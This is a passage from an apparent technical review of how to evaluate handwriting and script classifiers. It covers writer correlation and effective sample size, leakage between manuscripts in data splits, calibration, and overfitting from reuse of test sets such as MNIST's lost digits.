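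Even a correlation of 0.05 means that accuracy differs noticeably between writers. Suppose each writer has a personal accuracy, the share of their characters that the model would read correctly in the long run, and that errors are otherwise independent. Then r is the variance of these personal accuracies divided by p(1 − p), where p is their average. If p is 95% and r is 0.05, their standard deviation is 4.9 percentage points, so a writer whose characters the model reads correctly only 90% of the time would be quite ordinary.

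The table shows how the effective number of images depends on r. Its last two columns compare two ways of allocating 1,000 test images.

| Assumed r | Standard deviation of accuracy between writers | 160 images from 4 writers count as | Interval around 95% | 10 writers with 100 images each count as | 100 writers with 10 images each count as |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 points | 160 | 90.4–97.4% | 1,000 | 1,000 |
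| 0.01 | 2.2 points | 115 | 89.4–97.7% | 503 | 917 |
| 0.05 | 4.9 points | 54 | 85.7–98.4% | 168 | 690 |
| 0.10 | 6.9 points | 33 | 81.8–98.8% | 92 | 526 |
| 0.20 | 9.7 points | 18 | 75.1–99.2% | 48 | 357 |

At an r of 0.05, collecting the 1,000 images from 100 people instead of ten makes the effective sample size about four times as large. Collecting more pages from the same ten people adds very little, because as m grows, the effective sample size approaches the number of writers divided by r. At this correlation, ten writers can never provide the equivalent of more than 200 independent images, and the limit for the four held-out writers is 80.

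*Estimating Uncertainty in Classifier Performance with Applications to Large Language Models* (2026) finds the same pattern for texts. With 400 labelled texts, a score of 90% and a within-person correlation of 0.1, the interval extends about 4.3 points either side when each person contributes ten texts and 9.3 points when each contributes 50. Adding people therefore improves precision more than adding texts per person, though extra texts usually cost much less to collect.

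### Measured values of r

The 0.05 in these calculations is an assumption, and measured values for handwriting are hard to find. The information needed to estimate one for MNIST has been public since Yadav and Bottou traced its writers, but Wagstaff still calls it an open question whether some of those writers have more difficult handwriting than others.

Wagstaff's own experiment gives indirect evidence about r. She assembled five-digit US postal codes from MNIST-type digits, taking all five digits of a code from one writer. Her best network misread 0.83% of single digits. If errors were independent, it would have misread about 4.1% of the codes, but it misread 2.99%. Errors clustered in a few people's handwriting would lower the rate in this way, because several misread digits in the same code count as only one misread code. Wagstaff instead suggests that postal codes contain a different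 mix of digits from the MNIST test set, and that some digits are easier than others. Both explanations could be true, so the gap can't be converted into a value of r until someone separates the two effects.

*Variability and bias in experimentally measured classifier error rates*, an older study of images of 122,735 human chromosomes, also found that error estimates varied more than a simple model predicts. But the study changed both the training and test sets, so some of the extra variation may have come from the classifiers rather than from related test images.

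Tests of language models provide clearer measurements. *How Many Sources, Not Just How Many Problems* (Qiu, 2026) estimates the correlation r on two benchmarks whose questions come in groups. For school mathematics problems generated from shared templates, r was about 0.74. For programming tasks from the same software project, it was typically about 0.035, with values from 0.007 to 0.073 for most of the systems tested. The score on 100 mathematics problems had a standard deviation of 2.7 points when the problems came from 100 templates and 9.2 points when they came from ten. With ten templates, intervals that ignored the grouping contained the true score only 51% of the time.

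Neither value carries over directly to handwriting. Forty different characters written by one person are perhaps more like the tasks in a software project, which share a setting but differ in content. The Burmese contributors, who wrote the same digit hundreds of times on a page, produced something closer to variants of one template. Their r is probably higher than the invented benchmark's, but nobody has published the figure.

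The Burmese test set has 27,561 images from about 30 people, or roughly 920 images each. If the images were independent, the Wilson interval around the published accuracy of 99.83% would run from 99.77% to 99.87%. If r were only 0.01, they would count as about 2,700 independent images, and the interval would widen to 99.6% to 99.9%. If r were 0.05, they would count as fewer than 600, and the true accuracy could be as low as 99.0%, which means an error rate more than five times the published one. The model is very good on these images in any case, but a competing model that scored 99.6% on another 30 writers would not be demonstrably worse.

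Four writers are too few to give a reliable estimate of r. In the invented test, the usual estimate would be about 0.18 if all eight errors came from one writer, and zero if each writer accounted for two. Either pattern could arise from the same population of writers. Bowyer and colleagues simulated grouped questions and found that standard errors corrected for grouping still gave poor coverage in small samples, whereas a Bayesian model that included the groups did well. Qiu estimated r from separate data and widened the ordinary intervals by the square root of the design effect. For accuracy on a single attempt, this raised coverage to between 93% and 98% on the tests with few sources. A group with a new script could likewise estimate r from an earlier collection with known writers, although Qiu warns that r is specific to a particular pair of model and benchmark.

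### Ten thousand characters from a hundred writers

In *What size test set gives good error rate estimates?*, Guyon, Makhoul and colleagues (1998) calculated how many characters a handwriting recognition test needs for statistically significant results, given an expected error rate. Their main example is an error rate of around 1%. With at least 10,000 independent handwritten characters, they guarantee at 95% confidence that the true error rate is no worse than 1.25 times the measured one, and that a difference between two recognisers is significant if it is at least 0.3 times the measured error rate. If the best model scores 99.0% on such a test, its true accuracy is therefore at least 98.75% at that confidence level, and a rival's score must differ by about 0.3 percentage points to be significantly different.

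The number 10,000 makes sense if one counts errors instead of images. The standard error divided by the error rate is about 1 over the square root of the number of errors. A 1% error rate on 10,000 characters produces about 100 errors, so the standard error is about 10% of the error rate. *Design of experiments for the NIPS 2003 variable selection benchmark* cites the 1998 paper for a rule of thumb that gives the same result, which is that the number of test examples should be 100 divided by the error rate. By this rule, existing test sets become less adequate as models improve. A model with a 5% error rate needs 2,000 test images, and one as accurate as the Burmese network needs nearly 59,000, about twice as many as it was tested on.

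Guyon and colleagues suggest that the 10,000 independent characters could come from 100 writers, with 100 characters each. This assumes that r in the design effect is close to zero. At an r of 0.01, the same characters would count as about 5,000, and at 0.05 as about 1,700. At 0.05, the upper limit of the Wilson interval would be 1.6 times the measured error rate instead of 1.25 times. Using 100 writers is still good advice, because ten writers with 1,000 characters each would count as fewer than 200 characters at an r of 0.05. Few of the datasets described earlier have 100 writers for the test alone, and the Burmese set, one of the better ones, has about 30.

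### What a few images can settle

Small samples are much better at exposing a bad failure than at confirming a good result. Suppose a group claims that its model reads about 95% of any new writer's characters correctly. A fifth person then writes the 40 characters, and the model reads 20 of them correctly. The Wilson interval for this person's handwriting is roughly 35% to 65%, so bad luck with the choice of characters is not a credible explanation, and this one writer is enough to show that the claim is false. To claim that the model does badly on new writers in general, the group would need more people, because the fifth writer might be unusual.

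Detecting small differences takes far more images. With separate sets of independent images, distinguishing an accuracy of 95% from one of 96% takes about 3,300 images per set for the interval around the one-point difference to exclude zero. Testing both models on the same images usually reduces the number. Citing the 1998 paper's tables, Shmyrev (2010) says in *Intelligent Testing In ASR* that comparing two speech recognisers half a point apart, at a 10% error rate, requires about 13,000 words. Shmyrev was arguing that speech researchers use needlessly large test sets, yet 13,000 is still about 80 times the size of the invented 160-image set. A group with 160 images can't use them to rank two models whose accuracies differ by one point.

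All these intervals describe one trained model, so they don't include how much the score would change if the group retrained it with a different random seed. They are valid only if the group didn't choose the model by its test score and the test writers are a random sample of the people the claim is about. Volunteers from one college are at best a random sample of that college, so adding more of them makes the estimate more precise only for that college.

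MNIST's parent collection, which contains digits written by Census employees and high school students, shows how much the choice of writers can matter. Grother, in *Cross Validation Comparison Of NIST OCR Databases*, describes the two groups as socially distinct. The students' digits were harder to read, although Wagstaff notes that NIST had extracted the two groups' digits by different methods, so handwriting may not explain the whole difference. Testing a classifier on a million more digits from Census employees would have produced a very narrow interval for its accuracy, but no information about its accuracy on the students' digits.

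## What happens to accuracy when the same data are split differently

A confidence interval describes how precisely a test measures something, but what the test measures depends on how the data are split. In *Evaluation protocols for historical script classification*, Naryzhnyi, Popkov and Bakalin (2026) trained the same network twice on the same images of medieval Hebrew manuscripts, changing only the rule that divided the images into training and test data. The network classified 97.2% of the test pages correctly when the training and test pages came from the same manuscripts, but only 54.1% when they came from different manuscripts.

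The network names the type of script and does not read the text. Knowing the script type helps paleographers, the specialists in old handwriting, work out where and when a manuscript originated. They would use the network on manuscripts that nobody has classified yet, so the lower figure is the relevant one. That figure bears on claim 3, but for new manuscripts rather than new writers.

### The same pages under two protocols

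The images come from VML-HP-ext, a public dataset described in *Digital Hebrew Paleography* (Droby, Rabaev and colleagues, 2022). It contains 715 pages from 171 manuscripts, with a median of four pages per manuscript and a maximum of ten. Each of its 14 classes combines a regional style, such as Sephardic or Yemenite, with a square, semi-square or cursive way of writing.

Naryzhnyi and colleagues cut the pages into square patches, at most 60 per page and 31,653 in all. They trained ResNet50, a 50-layer convolutional network pretrained on a large collection of photographs, to classify the patches. To classify a whole page or manuscript, they averaged the network's output over all the patches from that page or manuscript. They fixed the length of training in advance and tuned no settings, so neither protocol gained an advantage from these choices.

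Both protocols use five-fold cross-validation. The page-wise protocol assigns pages to folds individually, so a manuscript with four pages usually has pages in both the training and test sets. The manuscript-disjoint protocol puts all the pages of a manuscript into the same fold. Under both protocols, each of the 715 pages is tested exactly once, by a network that was not trained on it.

| Unit classified | Page-wise split | Manuscript-disjoint split | Difference in percentage points (95% interval) |
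|---|---|---|---|
| Patch | 89.6% | 43.0% | 46.6 (40.8 to 52.2) |
| Page | 97.2% | 54.1% | 43.1 (35.9 to 50.1) |
| Manuscript | 99.4% | 59.1% | 40.4 (33.3 to 47.4) |

ResNet18, a smaller network, gave a similar difference of 45.6 points at page level, although its page-wise results came from five random 80/20 splits instead of folds.

### Resampling whole manuscripts

The intervals in the table come from a cluster bootstrap. A bootstrap estimates how much a result would vary between samples by drawing new samples from the existing data. In this version the unit of drawing is a manuscript:

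1. Draw 171 manuscripts at random from the 171, putting each one back after drawing it, so that some turn up several times and others not at all.
2. Take all the pages of the drawn manuscripts, together with the answers that the networks gave under each protocol.
3. Calculate the accuracy under each protocol and subtract one from the other.
4. Repeat this 10,000 times and discard the lowest and highest 2.5% of the differences.

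At page level, the remaining differences range from 35.9 to 50.1 points. The comparison is paired: each draw uses the same pages for both protocols, so an unusually difficult manuscript affects the results under both.

Drawing single pages instead of whole manuscripts would treat four pages by one scribe on one stock of parchment as four independent pieces of evidence. The standard formula for 715 independent pages gives an interval of about 50.4% to 57.8% around the 54.1% accuracy. The cluster bootstrap gives 47.0% to 61.4%, roughly twice as wide. The 715 pages carry only about as much information as 180 independent pages, slightly more than the number of manuscripts, because the network mostly got either all or none of a manuscript's pages right.

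### The official blind test

VML-HP-ext also has an official split, with 400 training pages from 130 manuscripts. Its "typical" test set contains 143 other pages from the same manuscripts, and its "blind" test set contains 172 pages from the remaining 41. Naryzhnyi and colleagues trained ResNet50 on the official training pages. The model again reached 97.2% on the typical set, but it reached 39.0% on the blind set, with an interval from 25.6% to 52.8%. The interval is wide because the blind set covers only 41 manuscripts.

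The blind result is 15 points below the manuscript-disjoint one, although both tests use only unfamiliar manuscripts. The difference in training data is a likely explanation. With five folds, a network trains on about 570 pages, including pages from other manuscripts in the blind group, whereas the official split removes the whole group and leaves 400 pages. Harder manuscripts do not explain the gap, because the networks classified 57.6% of the pages from the same 41 manuscripts correctly under the manuscript-disjoint protocol. Naryzhnyi and colleagues conclude that even 54.1% is probably optimistic for entirely new material. They did not try keeping whole libraries or digitisation campaigns apart, which would have been closer to a test of claim 4 (a new collection).

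### How a network recognises a familiar manuscript

Data leakage occurs when training and test data share information that will be missing in actual use. Here they share whatever identifies a manuscript. Each manuscript counts as one script type, so a network that recognises the manuscript can give the right answer without having learned anything general about the script.

Some of the patches make this visible because they show only a trimmed page edge, a binding or the surface behind the page. Naryzhnyi and colleagues flagged such patches automatically and inspected 60 of them, of which 52 contained no writing. The network classified 73% of the flagged patches correctly when it had trained on other pages of the same manuscript and 25% when it had not. An image without letters cannot show a script type, so the network must have relied on the material or the conditions of photography.

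A simple model gives an idea of how often this would have to happen. Let h be the share of cases in which the network recognises the manuscript and therefore answers correctly, and suppose that in all other cases it does as well as on unfamiliar manuscripts, with accuracy a. Its accuracy on familiar manuscripts is then

A = h + (1 − h) · a

The two accuracies give an h of about 64% for the flagged patches. For whole pages, where the accuracies are 97.2% and 54.1%, h is about 94%. The model is crude because it attributes the whole difference between the protocols to recognition, but it suggests that the network identified most of the manuscripts it had seen.

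Parchment and lighting explain only part of the gap. Naryzhnyi and colleagues repeated the experiment after binarizing the patches, which turns every pixel into either ink or background and so removes stains, colour and page texture. They had decided beforehand that a remaining gap of at least 30 points, with an interval excluding zero, would rule out background as the whole explanation. The gap was 39.3 points at page level, and 42.0 when they retrained the network for the manuscript-disjoint split. On the original grey images, the gap was still 42.8 points without the flagged patches.

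Binarized patches still show the scribe's hand, letter size, line spacing and the outlines of page edges. Nobody has tested which of these the network uses. The scribe's hand is a property of the writing, but it helps with the next manuscript only if the same person wrote it. Naryzhnyi and colleagues mapped which parts of a patch most influenced the network's answers. About 26% of the influence fell on ink under both protocols, so the coarse maps did not help locate the source of the leakage.

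### High confidence on unfamiliar manuscripts

A classifier attaches a probability, called its confidence, to the class it chooses. Users may want to use it to decide which answers to check. Confidence is well calibrated if, for example, answers given with 70% confidence are right 70% of the time.

Under the page-wise protocol, mean confidence was 92% and accuracy was 97%, so the network was, if anything, slightly underconfident. On unfamiliar manuscripts, mean confidence was 70% and accuracy was 54%. The mismatch was worse for single patches. Among the 19,034 patches in the most confident group, mean confidence was 99% and accuracy was 54%. A test set that shares manuscripts with the training set reveals neither this overconfidence nor the errors.

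The usual summary is the expected calibration error, which sorts the answers into groups by confidence and averages the gap between confidence and accuracy:

ECE = Σ (n_b / n) · |accuracy_b − confidence_b|

Here n_b is the number of answers in group b, and n is the total number of answers. At patch level, the measure was 0.065 with shared manuscripts and 0.444 with unseen ones.

The network's confidence was still somewhat useful for finding errors. On pages from unseen manuscripts, 67% of the answers in the more confident half were right, compared with 41% in the less confident half, so a paleographer with limited time could check the less confident half first. Binarizing the images removed most of the overconfidence for whole pages, where mean confidence was then 61% and accuracy 58%, but not for patches.

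### What the 43 points include

The two protocols differ in the number of training manuscripts and the balance of classes, as well as in whether the network has trained on pages from the test manuscript. The page-wise training data contain 169 to 171 manuscripts, while the manuscript-disjoint training data contain 136 or 137, so the network trains on fewer examples of how a script type can vary. The manuscript-disjoint folds are also less balanced, with only 12 or 13 of the 14 classes in each test set. Naryzhnyi and colleagues therefore describe the 43-point difference in accuracy as the combined effect of grouping by manuscript. Separating the causes would require removing a similar number of unrelated manuscripts from the page-wise training data.

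The size of the gap also depends on how well the network classifies new manuscripts. Naryzhnyi and colleagues' network classified 33% of the blind patches correctly. Droby and colleagues, who scaled each patch to contain about five lines of text and trained for longer, had reached 52% on grey patches and 62% on binarized ones with the same architecture. Another network, VGG19, classified 70.4% of their blind pages correctly, and Naryzhnyi and colleagues cite a best result of 75% from the same group. A model that classifies 75% of unseen pages correctly can gain at most 25 points from leakage. Droby and colleagues' 2022 results may be somewhat too high, because they compared input types and networks by their scores on the blind set. Even so, 43 points is an estimate for one way of preparing the data and training the network, and other pipelines could have a considerably smaller gap.

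Despite these two cautions, the page-wise score is not a good estimate of accuracy on new manuscripts, because even the best blind result is more than 20 points lower.

### Two runs of one procedure

The same experiments contain a useful warning about what a bootstrap interval covers. In part of their work, Naryzhnyi and colleagues trained on soft labels, which spread the correct answer over several classes according to an expert's judgement. They used two measures of training error, cross-entropy and the Kullback–Leibler divergence. If q is the expert's distribution over the classes and p the network's, the two are related by

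KL(q, p) = −Σ q log p + Σ q log q

The first term on the right is the cross-entropy. The second does not contain p, so changing the network's weights does not affect it. Both measures therefore lead to the same corrections during training, and they produced identical predictions with the same random seed on the same later hardware.

Earlier runs on another graphics processor did not reproduce exactly, even with a fixed seed. One network classified 57.9% of the manuscripts correctly and the other 62.6%. The interval around this 4.7-point difference ran from 1.2 to 8.8 points, which excludes zero. The difference is therefore statistically significant by the usual criterion, even though the same procedure produced both networks.

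The bootstrap correctly estimates how the comparison between two finished networks would vary with other test manuscripts. The interval can show that one of these networks is better than the other, but not that one training method is better, because, like the intervals discussed earlier, it leaves out the effect of retraining. It also does not account for the networks for different folds sharing most of their training data. Naryzhnyi and colleagues therefore treat their intervals as a lower bound on the uncertainty.

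Accuracy at manuscript level varied by 5.3 points across four runs with soft labels and by 1.8 points across three runs with ordinary labels. Both ranges are small compared with the 40-point gap between protocols. But variation on this scale could account for the entire result of a paper that trains a new network design once and reports a three-point gain.

### Other manuscript collections

In *VML-HP*, Droby, Kurar Barakat and colleagues tested seven networks on an earlier version of the Hebrew dataset, with 537 pages in 15 classes. The networks correctly classified between 93.2% and 100% of unseen pages from familiar manuscripts, but between 26.7% and 39.7% of pages from unseen manuscripts. Each test used a single fixed split and had no uncertainty interval, but accuracy fell by at least 59 points for every network.

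The typical test set was also little help in choosing between networks. Four of them all scored 98.63% on it, but scored 29.5%, 34.3%, 38.4% and 39.7% on the blind set. VGG11 had a perfect score on the typical set and came third on the blind one.

Droby and colleagues also asked a paleographer to classify 75 patches. The paleographer got 70% right, although this was only one person and paleographers normally work with whole pages. ResNet50's accuracy of over 99% on patches from familiar manuscripts is suspicious by comparison. Filtering out part of the background raised its accuracy on blind pages from 39.7% to 49.3%, which fits the explanation that it had relied partly on the look of the page.

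In *Different Strokes for Different Folks*, Abushahla, Panopio and colleagues (2026) tried to identify the writer of a single line of Arabic text, using Muharaf, a collection of manuscripts from the 19th to the 21st century. A model for this task chooses from a fixed list of writers, so every writer has to appear in the training data, and the strictest split available separates pages rather than writers. The best accuracy fell from 99.05% when lines from the same page appeared in both training and test data to 78.61% when whole pages were kept apart.

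This comparison is less controlled than the Hebrew one. Naryzhnyi and colleagues point out that the test by line has 179 writers and the test by page has 71. Some writers in the collection have only one page, which can't be in both the training and test sets when the data are split by page. Identifying a writer among 71 is normally easier than among 179, so the effect of shared pages may be larger than the 20-point difference, but the two accuracy figures alone can't confirm this.

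### Isolated characters

Predicting script types or writers' names is a different task from recognizing characters. Two experiments compared splits on isolated Latin letters, using motion signals from a pen instead of images. Wehbi, Eskofier and colleagues collected letters from 114 people for *Digitizing Handwriting with a Sensor Pen* (2021), and Chen, Xie and He collected letters from 20 for *Motion-Based Handwriting Recognition* (2021). The table shows how many people supplied training data in the writer-disjoint tests.

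| Experiment | Training writers | Random split | Writer-disjoint split | Drop in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wehbi and colleagues, capitals, convolutional network | 90 | 91.0% | 87.0% | 4.1 |
| Wehbi and colleagues, small letters, convolutional network | 90 | 86.3% | 81.1% | 5.1 |
| Wehbi and colleagues, small letters, recurrent network | 90 | 72.0% | 70.0% | 2.0 |
| Chen and colleagues, small letters, recurrent network | 16 | 86.6% | 53.6% | 33.0 |
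| Chen and colleagues, small letters, nearest neighbours | 16 | 71.8% | 12.8% | 59.0 |

The nearest-neighbour method in the last row shows why copies by the same person matter. It gives a new example the most common label among the stored training examples most similar to it. Each person in Chen and colleagues' data wrote every letter 20 times, so with 80% of the data in training, a test letter had about 15 other copies by the same writer among the stored examples, and the method could easily find one. With an unfamiliar writer there were no such copies, and accuracy fell to 12.8%, compared with about 4% for guessing among 26 letters.

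The two experiments can't show how much of the difference in leakage comes from the number of writers. Chen and colleagues used a home-made sensor and a single writer-disjoint split with two test writers, so 53.6% is a very rough estimate. Wehbi and colleagues repeated their test five times, with 24 writers each time. They also cite an earlier study with the same pen hardware, in which accuracy on lowercase letters was 94% for familiar writers and 52% for unfamiliar ones. They attribute their better result for new writers to cleaner data preparation and a different type of network. If they are right, better methods can close much of the gap with the same type of data. Motion signals also record how a person holds and moves a pen, which may vary more than the shapes left on paper, so none of these drops can be used to predict the drop for images.

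### When leakage matters little

The Burmese digit network described earlier is the opposite case. It reached 99.83% on about 30 writers whose digits were not in its training data, so a random split could have raised its score by at most 0.17 points. In general, if a model's accuracy under a writer-disjoint split is a, leakage can add at most 1 − a. This limit can't be calculated without a writer-disjoint result, and it is only as precise as that result. If the true accuracy on new writers were 99.0%, the lowest value considered above for that test set, leakage could add up to one point.

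A network gains little from recognizing the writer when it only has to classify ten digits with fairly stable shapes. Simplifying the Hebrew task had a similar effect. When Droby and colleagues had the networks distinguish only square from cursive script, all seven correctly classified every typical page and between 80.2% and 94.2% of the blind pages, so the gap shrank to between 6 and 20 points. Droby and colleagues attribute this to the larger number of examples per class. Accuracy also had less room to fall, because the blind set has twice as many square pages as cursive ones and always answering "square" would be right about two thirds of the time.

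Leakage matters most where the shared source determines the label. A Hebrew manuscript has one script type, so recognising the manuscript is enough to identify the script type. In a character dataset where every person writes every character, recognising the person doesn't reveal the character, though similar copies still help. Gorges, van der Loop and colleagues (2026) used a similar design in *ICDAR 2026 Competition on Writer Identification and Pen Classification from Hand-Drawn Circles*. They asked 66 people to draw circles with each of eight pens, and competitors had to identify the pen. The best entries were right on 92.7% of the circles, although about 43% of the full test set came from people absent from the training data. Accuracy was still higher for writers who were in the training data. When splitting the data, the organisers also kept together circles drawn by the same writer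 on the same page with the same pen, because traces of the paper, printer or scanner could otherwise have revealed the pen.

A writer-disjoint split does not remove every such clue. For example, the Bangla compound characters all come from one phase of collection, so images from that phase would still be in both training and test data.

Training and test data can share manuscripts or writers when the intended use involves the same ones. A library that has transcribed 30 pages of a long manuscript and wants a model to read the rest should test on other pages of that manuscript. Likewise, a pen that adapts to its owner should be tested on that owner's handwriting. In these cases the familiar-source score measures the relevant performance, which is close to what claim 2 describes, and a writer-disjoint score would underestimate it.

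With some datasets, researchers can measure accuracy on both familiar and unfamiliar writers. *BullingerDB* (Peer, Scius-Bertrand and colleagues, 2026) contains half a million lines from letters to and from a 16th-century Swiss reformer. One test set contains new letters by 144 writers who also appear in training, and the other contains letters by 652 writers who do not. The difference between the two scores would reflect more than familiarity, because the writers in the first set have at least 50 letters each, while those in the second were occasional correspondents.

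Other datasets lack the records needed for such a test. Naryzhnyi and colleagues looked for a second collection on which to repeat their experiment. One candidate, a dataset of medieval Latin handwriting, had no manuscript shelfmark for 3,522 of its 3,540 training images. *Does a Modern-Handwriting Warm-Up Help Historical Arabic OCR?* (2026) uses Muharaf's original split to test text recognition and cautions that nobody can verify whether that split separates the writers, because the public release has no writer identifiers. Abushahla and colleagues, however, found writer labels for 28% of the public lines and extended them to 87% by working through signatures, addresses and family letters. Those labels could be used to check most of the split.

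## What repeated use of one fixed test set does to its results

A writer-disjoint test set measures accuracy on new writers only if it doesn't influence the choice of model. Researchers often try a setting, check the test score, keep the setting if the score improved, and then try another. After enough rounds, the chosen model fits the test images somewhat better than other images from the same source. This is called overfitting to the test set, and it can happen even if the training data contains no test images.

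### How choosing a winner raises its score

Suppose a group trains 20 models for the invented benchmark with 160 test images, and each model would correctly read 95% of all such characters. A model makes eight errors on the test on average, but some make fewer by luck. If the models err independently, the best of the 20 makes between three and four errors on average, and the group reports an accuracy of about 98%. On 160 fresh images, that model would average 95%. With 10,000 test images, the best of the 20 would score only about 95.4% on average.

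Leakage and distribution shift can also make a published score higher than a later one, but for different reasons. Leakage inflates the score even if the group trains a single model and tests it once. With a distribution shift, the first score may be perfectly accurate for its own source, and the later images are simply different. Recht, Roelofs and colleagues (2019), in *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?*, split the difference between a model's error rates on an old test set S and a new one S′ into three parts:

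L_S − L_S′ = (L_S − L_D) + (L_D − L_D′) + (L_D′ − L_S′)

L_D and L_D′ are the error rates a model would have on unlimited images from the old and new sources. The first part is the effect of adapting models to the old test set, the second is the distribution shift, and the third is chance. To isolate the first part, researchers need a second, unused test set from the old source, which few benchmarks have.

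### The lost MNIST digits

MNIST has a second, unused test set by accident. Its makers prepared 60,000 test digits but distributed only 10,000, possibly because computers of the time were too slow to handle more, and the other 50,000 were lost. To recover them, Yadav and Bottou processed the original NIST scans, matched the results to the published training images, and adjusted the cropping and resizing until their images were nearly identical to the published ones. They then applied the same steps to the rest of the test digits.

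LeNet5, a convolutional network from the 1990s, misread 0.82% of the 10,000 public test digits and 1.08% of the 50,000 that nobody had used. It misread 0.81% of the reconstructed versions of the public digits, so flaws in the reconstruction don't explain the difference. The table shows the error rates of six of the models trained on MNIST.

| Model | Public 10,000 digits | Unused 50,000 digits |
|---|---|---|
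| Nearest neighbours | 2.95% | 3.19% |
| Support vector machine | 1.47% | 1.80% |
| LeNet5 | 0.82% | 1.08% |
| ResNet-18 | 0.41% | 0.51% |
| VGG-11 | 0.37% | 0.53% |
| Best combination of networks | 0.24% | 0.32% |

All six models have higher error rates on the unused digits, but only ResNet-18 and VGG-11 swap ranks, and their error rates were almost equal on both tests. Yadav and Bottou conclude that 25 years of reuse did far less harm than many researchers had feared.

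The increase for LeNet5 is about 2.5 times its standard error if the images are independent, so chance alone is an unlikely explanation. Overuse of the test set may not explain the whole increase, because the unused digits may be slightly harder. Nearly half of the public test digits come from only 48 Census employees, while the unused digits include many other people's handwriting. The error rate of the nearest-neighbour method, which has very little to tune, also rose, though chance could explain that increase.

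### Why the order holds better than the scores

When two models are tested on the same images, they share the luck of the draw. A test with many sloppy digits lowers both scores and has less effect on the difference between them. Yadav and Bottou therefore recommend a paired comparison, which ignores the images that both models read correctly and those that both misread. Let n₁₂ be the number of images that only the first model gets wrong, and n₂₁ the number that only the second gets wrong. If the models were equally good, each of these images would be like a coin toss that adds 1 to the difference n₁₂ − n₂₁ or subtracts 1 from it. Each toss has a variance of 1, so the standard error of the difference is √(n₁₂ + n₂₁). The first model counts as worse if

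(n₁₂ − n₂₁)/n ≥ z · √(n₁₂ + n₂₁)/n

where n is the number of test images and z is about 1.64 for 95% confidence in a one-sided comparison.

In the paper's example, one model makes 200 errors on 10,000 images and another makes 170. Both models get the same 160 images wrong, so 40 errors are made only by the first model and 10 only by the second. The difference of 30 errors is 4.2 times its standard error of 7.1.

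Anyone who makes enough comparisons will eventually find a large difference by chance. The Bonferroni correction accounts for this by dividing the accepted 5% risk of a false alarm by the number of comparisons. With this correction, the second model still counts as better if researchers made no more than 4,545 comparisons. The individual error rates become uncertain much sooner. After 50 experiments, the corrected interval around the first model's 2% error rate extends about half a percentage point either side, which includes the second model's 1.7%. The simple correction assumes that researchers planned all the comparisons in advance, but they usually choose the next model after seeing the last result. A guarantee for that case requires more elaborate theory.

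Two larger studies from 2019 also found that model rankings hold up when a test set is reused. Recht and colleagues built new test sets for two collections of photographs, CIFAR-10 and ImageNet, following the original procedures as closely as possible. Accuracy fell by 3 to 15 points on CIFAR-10 and by 11 to 14 on ImageNet, but the order of the models hardly changed. Each extra point of accuracy on the old CIFAR-10 test set corresponded to about 1.7 extra points on the new one. If later models had owed their gains to tuning on the old test set, their lead should have shrunk on the new one, so Recht and colleagues attribute the drops mainly to slightly harder images.

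In *A Meta-Analysis of Overfitting in Machine Learning*, Roelofs, Shankar and colleagues (2019) examined over one hundred competitions on the website Kaggle. Participants in these competitions repeatedly check their models against a public ranking, but a test set used only once decides the final ranking. The researchers found little evidence of substantial overfitting.

### Comparing models on 160 images

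In the paired formula, n cancels from both sides, so the result depends only on the images that exactly one model gets wrong. A small test set contains few of these. The two models in the example above differ on 50 of 10,000 images, so on 160 similar images they would differ on fewer than one on average.

The formula is also too lenient when there are so few differences. It accepts a result of three to none, although chance alone would give a particular model all three one time in eight. The exact version, McNemar's test, uses the binomial distribution and requires at least five images on which the models differ, all in favour of the same model. If the group had no prior reason to expect that model to win, the test requires six. The table applies the exact one-sided test to the 160 images, with a Bonferroni correction in the last column.

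| Images that only one model misreads | Result needed in a single comparison | Difference in accuracy | Result needed with 20 comparisons |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 5 to 0 | 3.1 points | Impossible |
| 10 | 9 to 1 | 5.0 points | 10 to 0 |
| 16 | 12 to 4 | 5.0 points | 14 to 2 |
| 20 | 15 to 5 | 6.3 points | 17 to 3 |

The hypothetical model made eight errors. A second model can be called better if it corrects five of them and makes no new ones, which gives it an accuracy of 98.1%. If it makes one new error, it has to correct seven. If it makes two, it would have to correct nine, but there are only eight. When the test is corrected for 20 comparisons, even a model with no errors would fail it. These are minimum requirements, because characters by the same writer are not independent.

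A large test set doesn't guarantee a clear answer either. *Confusion-Adaptive Margin Learning for Handwritten Letter Recognition* (Nouri, 2026) compared a new training method with a standard one on 20,800 Latin letters. The new method corrected 124 errors and introduced 116. McNemar's test gave a p-value of 0.65, meaning that equally good models would produce a difference at least this large 65% of the time. Nouri also tested both models on ten artificially altered versions of the letters. The smallest p-value was 0.08, which rose to 0.81 after the Holm correction for multiple comparisons. Nouri used a separate part of the training data to identify the letters the network confused, because using the test errors to design the method would have compromised the test.

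### How much tuning on a small test set adds

In *On Hyperparameter Tuning on the Test Set*, Fregonara, Viering and van Gemert (2026) directly measured the effect of tuning on the test set. For each network design, they trained 30 versions with different settings and random seeds. They picked the version with the best score on the test set and the version with the best score on a validation set, a separate part of the data reserved for such choices. The difference between the two versions' test scores is the gain from tuning on the test set. They repeated this 30 times for each of eight designs per dataset, with a new division of the data each time.

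Choosing models on the test set instead of the validation set produced an average gain of 0.08 to 0.18 points on CIFAR-10, where each test set had about 11,040 images. The gain was 0.7 to 1.6 points on MNIST-1D, a set of one-dimensional signals modelled on MNIST, where the test sets had about 736 examples. It reached 2.8 points on a language task with about 509 test examples. The CIFAR-10 gain was not a real improvement, because the models chosen on the test set did no better on 2,000 fresh images than those chosen on the validation set.

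In the experiments by Fregonara and colleagues, tuning on the test set raised scores by about half to one standard error on each of the five datasets, averaged over the designs. If the same held for a test set of 160 images and an accuracy of 95%, the gain would be roughly one to one and a half percentage points. This is a rough extrapolation, and a person who adjusts settings step by step in response to the scores might gain more than their random search did.

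They also report that tuning on the test set hardly changed the ranking of the designs, and argue that it does little harm if everyone does it and discloses it. But they ranked averages over 30 runs, whereas a group with one fixed split usually has a single run. On MNIST-1D, the two best designs averaged 64.6% and 64.3%, while results for the same design had a standard deviation of about two points between runs. A different split and seed could easily reverse their order. On CIFAR-10, the standard deviation was only 0.2 to 0.3 points. The evidence that rankings change little is therefore good for large test sets and for averages over many splits, but it doesn't apply to a ranking from one small test set.

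Character benchmarks have many classes, which can reduce how much test-set reuse inflates scores, according to work reviewed in *What Fits (Into Few Tokens) Doesn't Overfit* (2026). With two classes, learning that a prediction is wrong reveals the correct label, but with 40 characters it rules out only one label.

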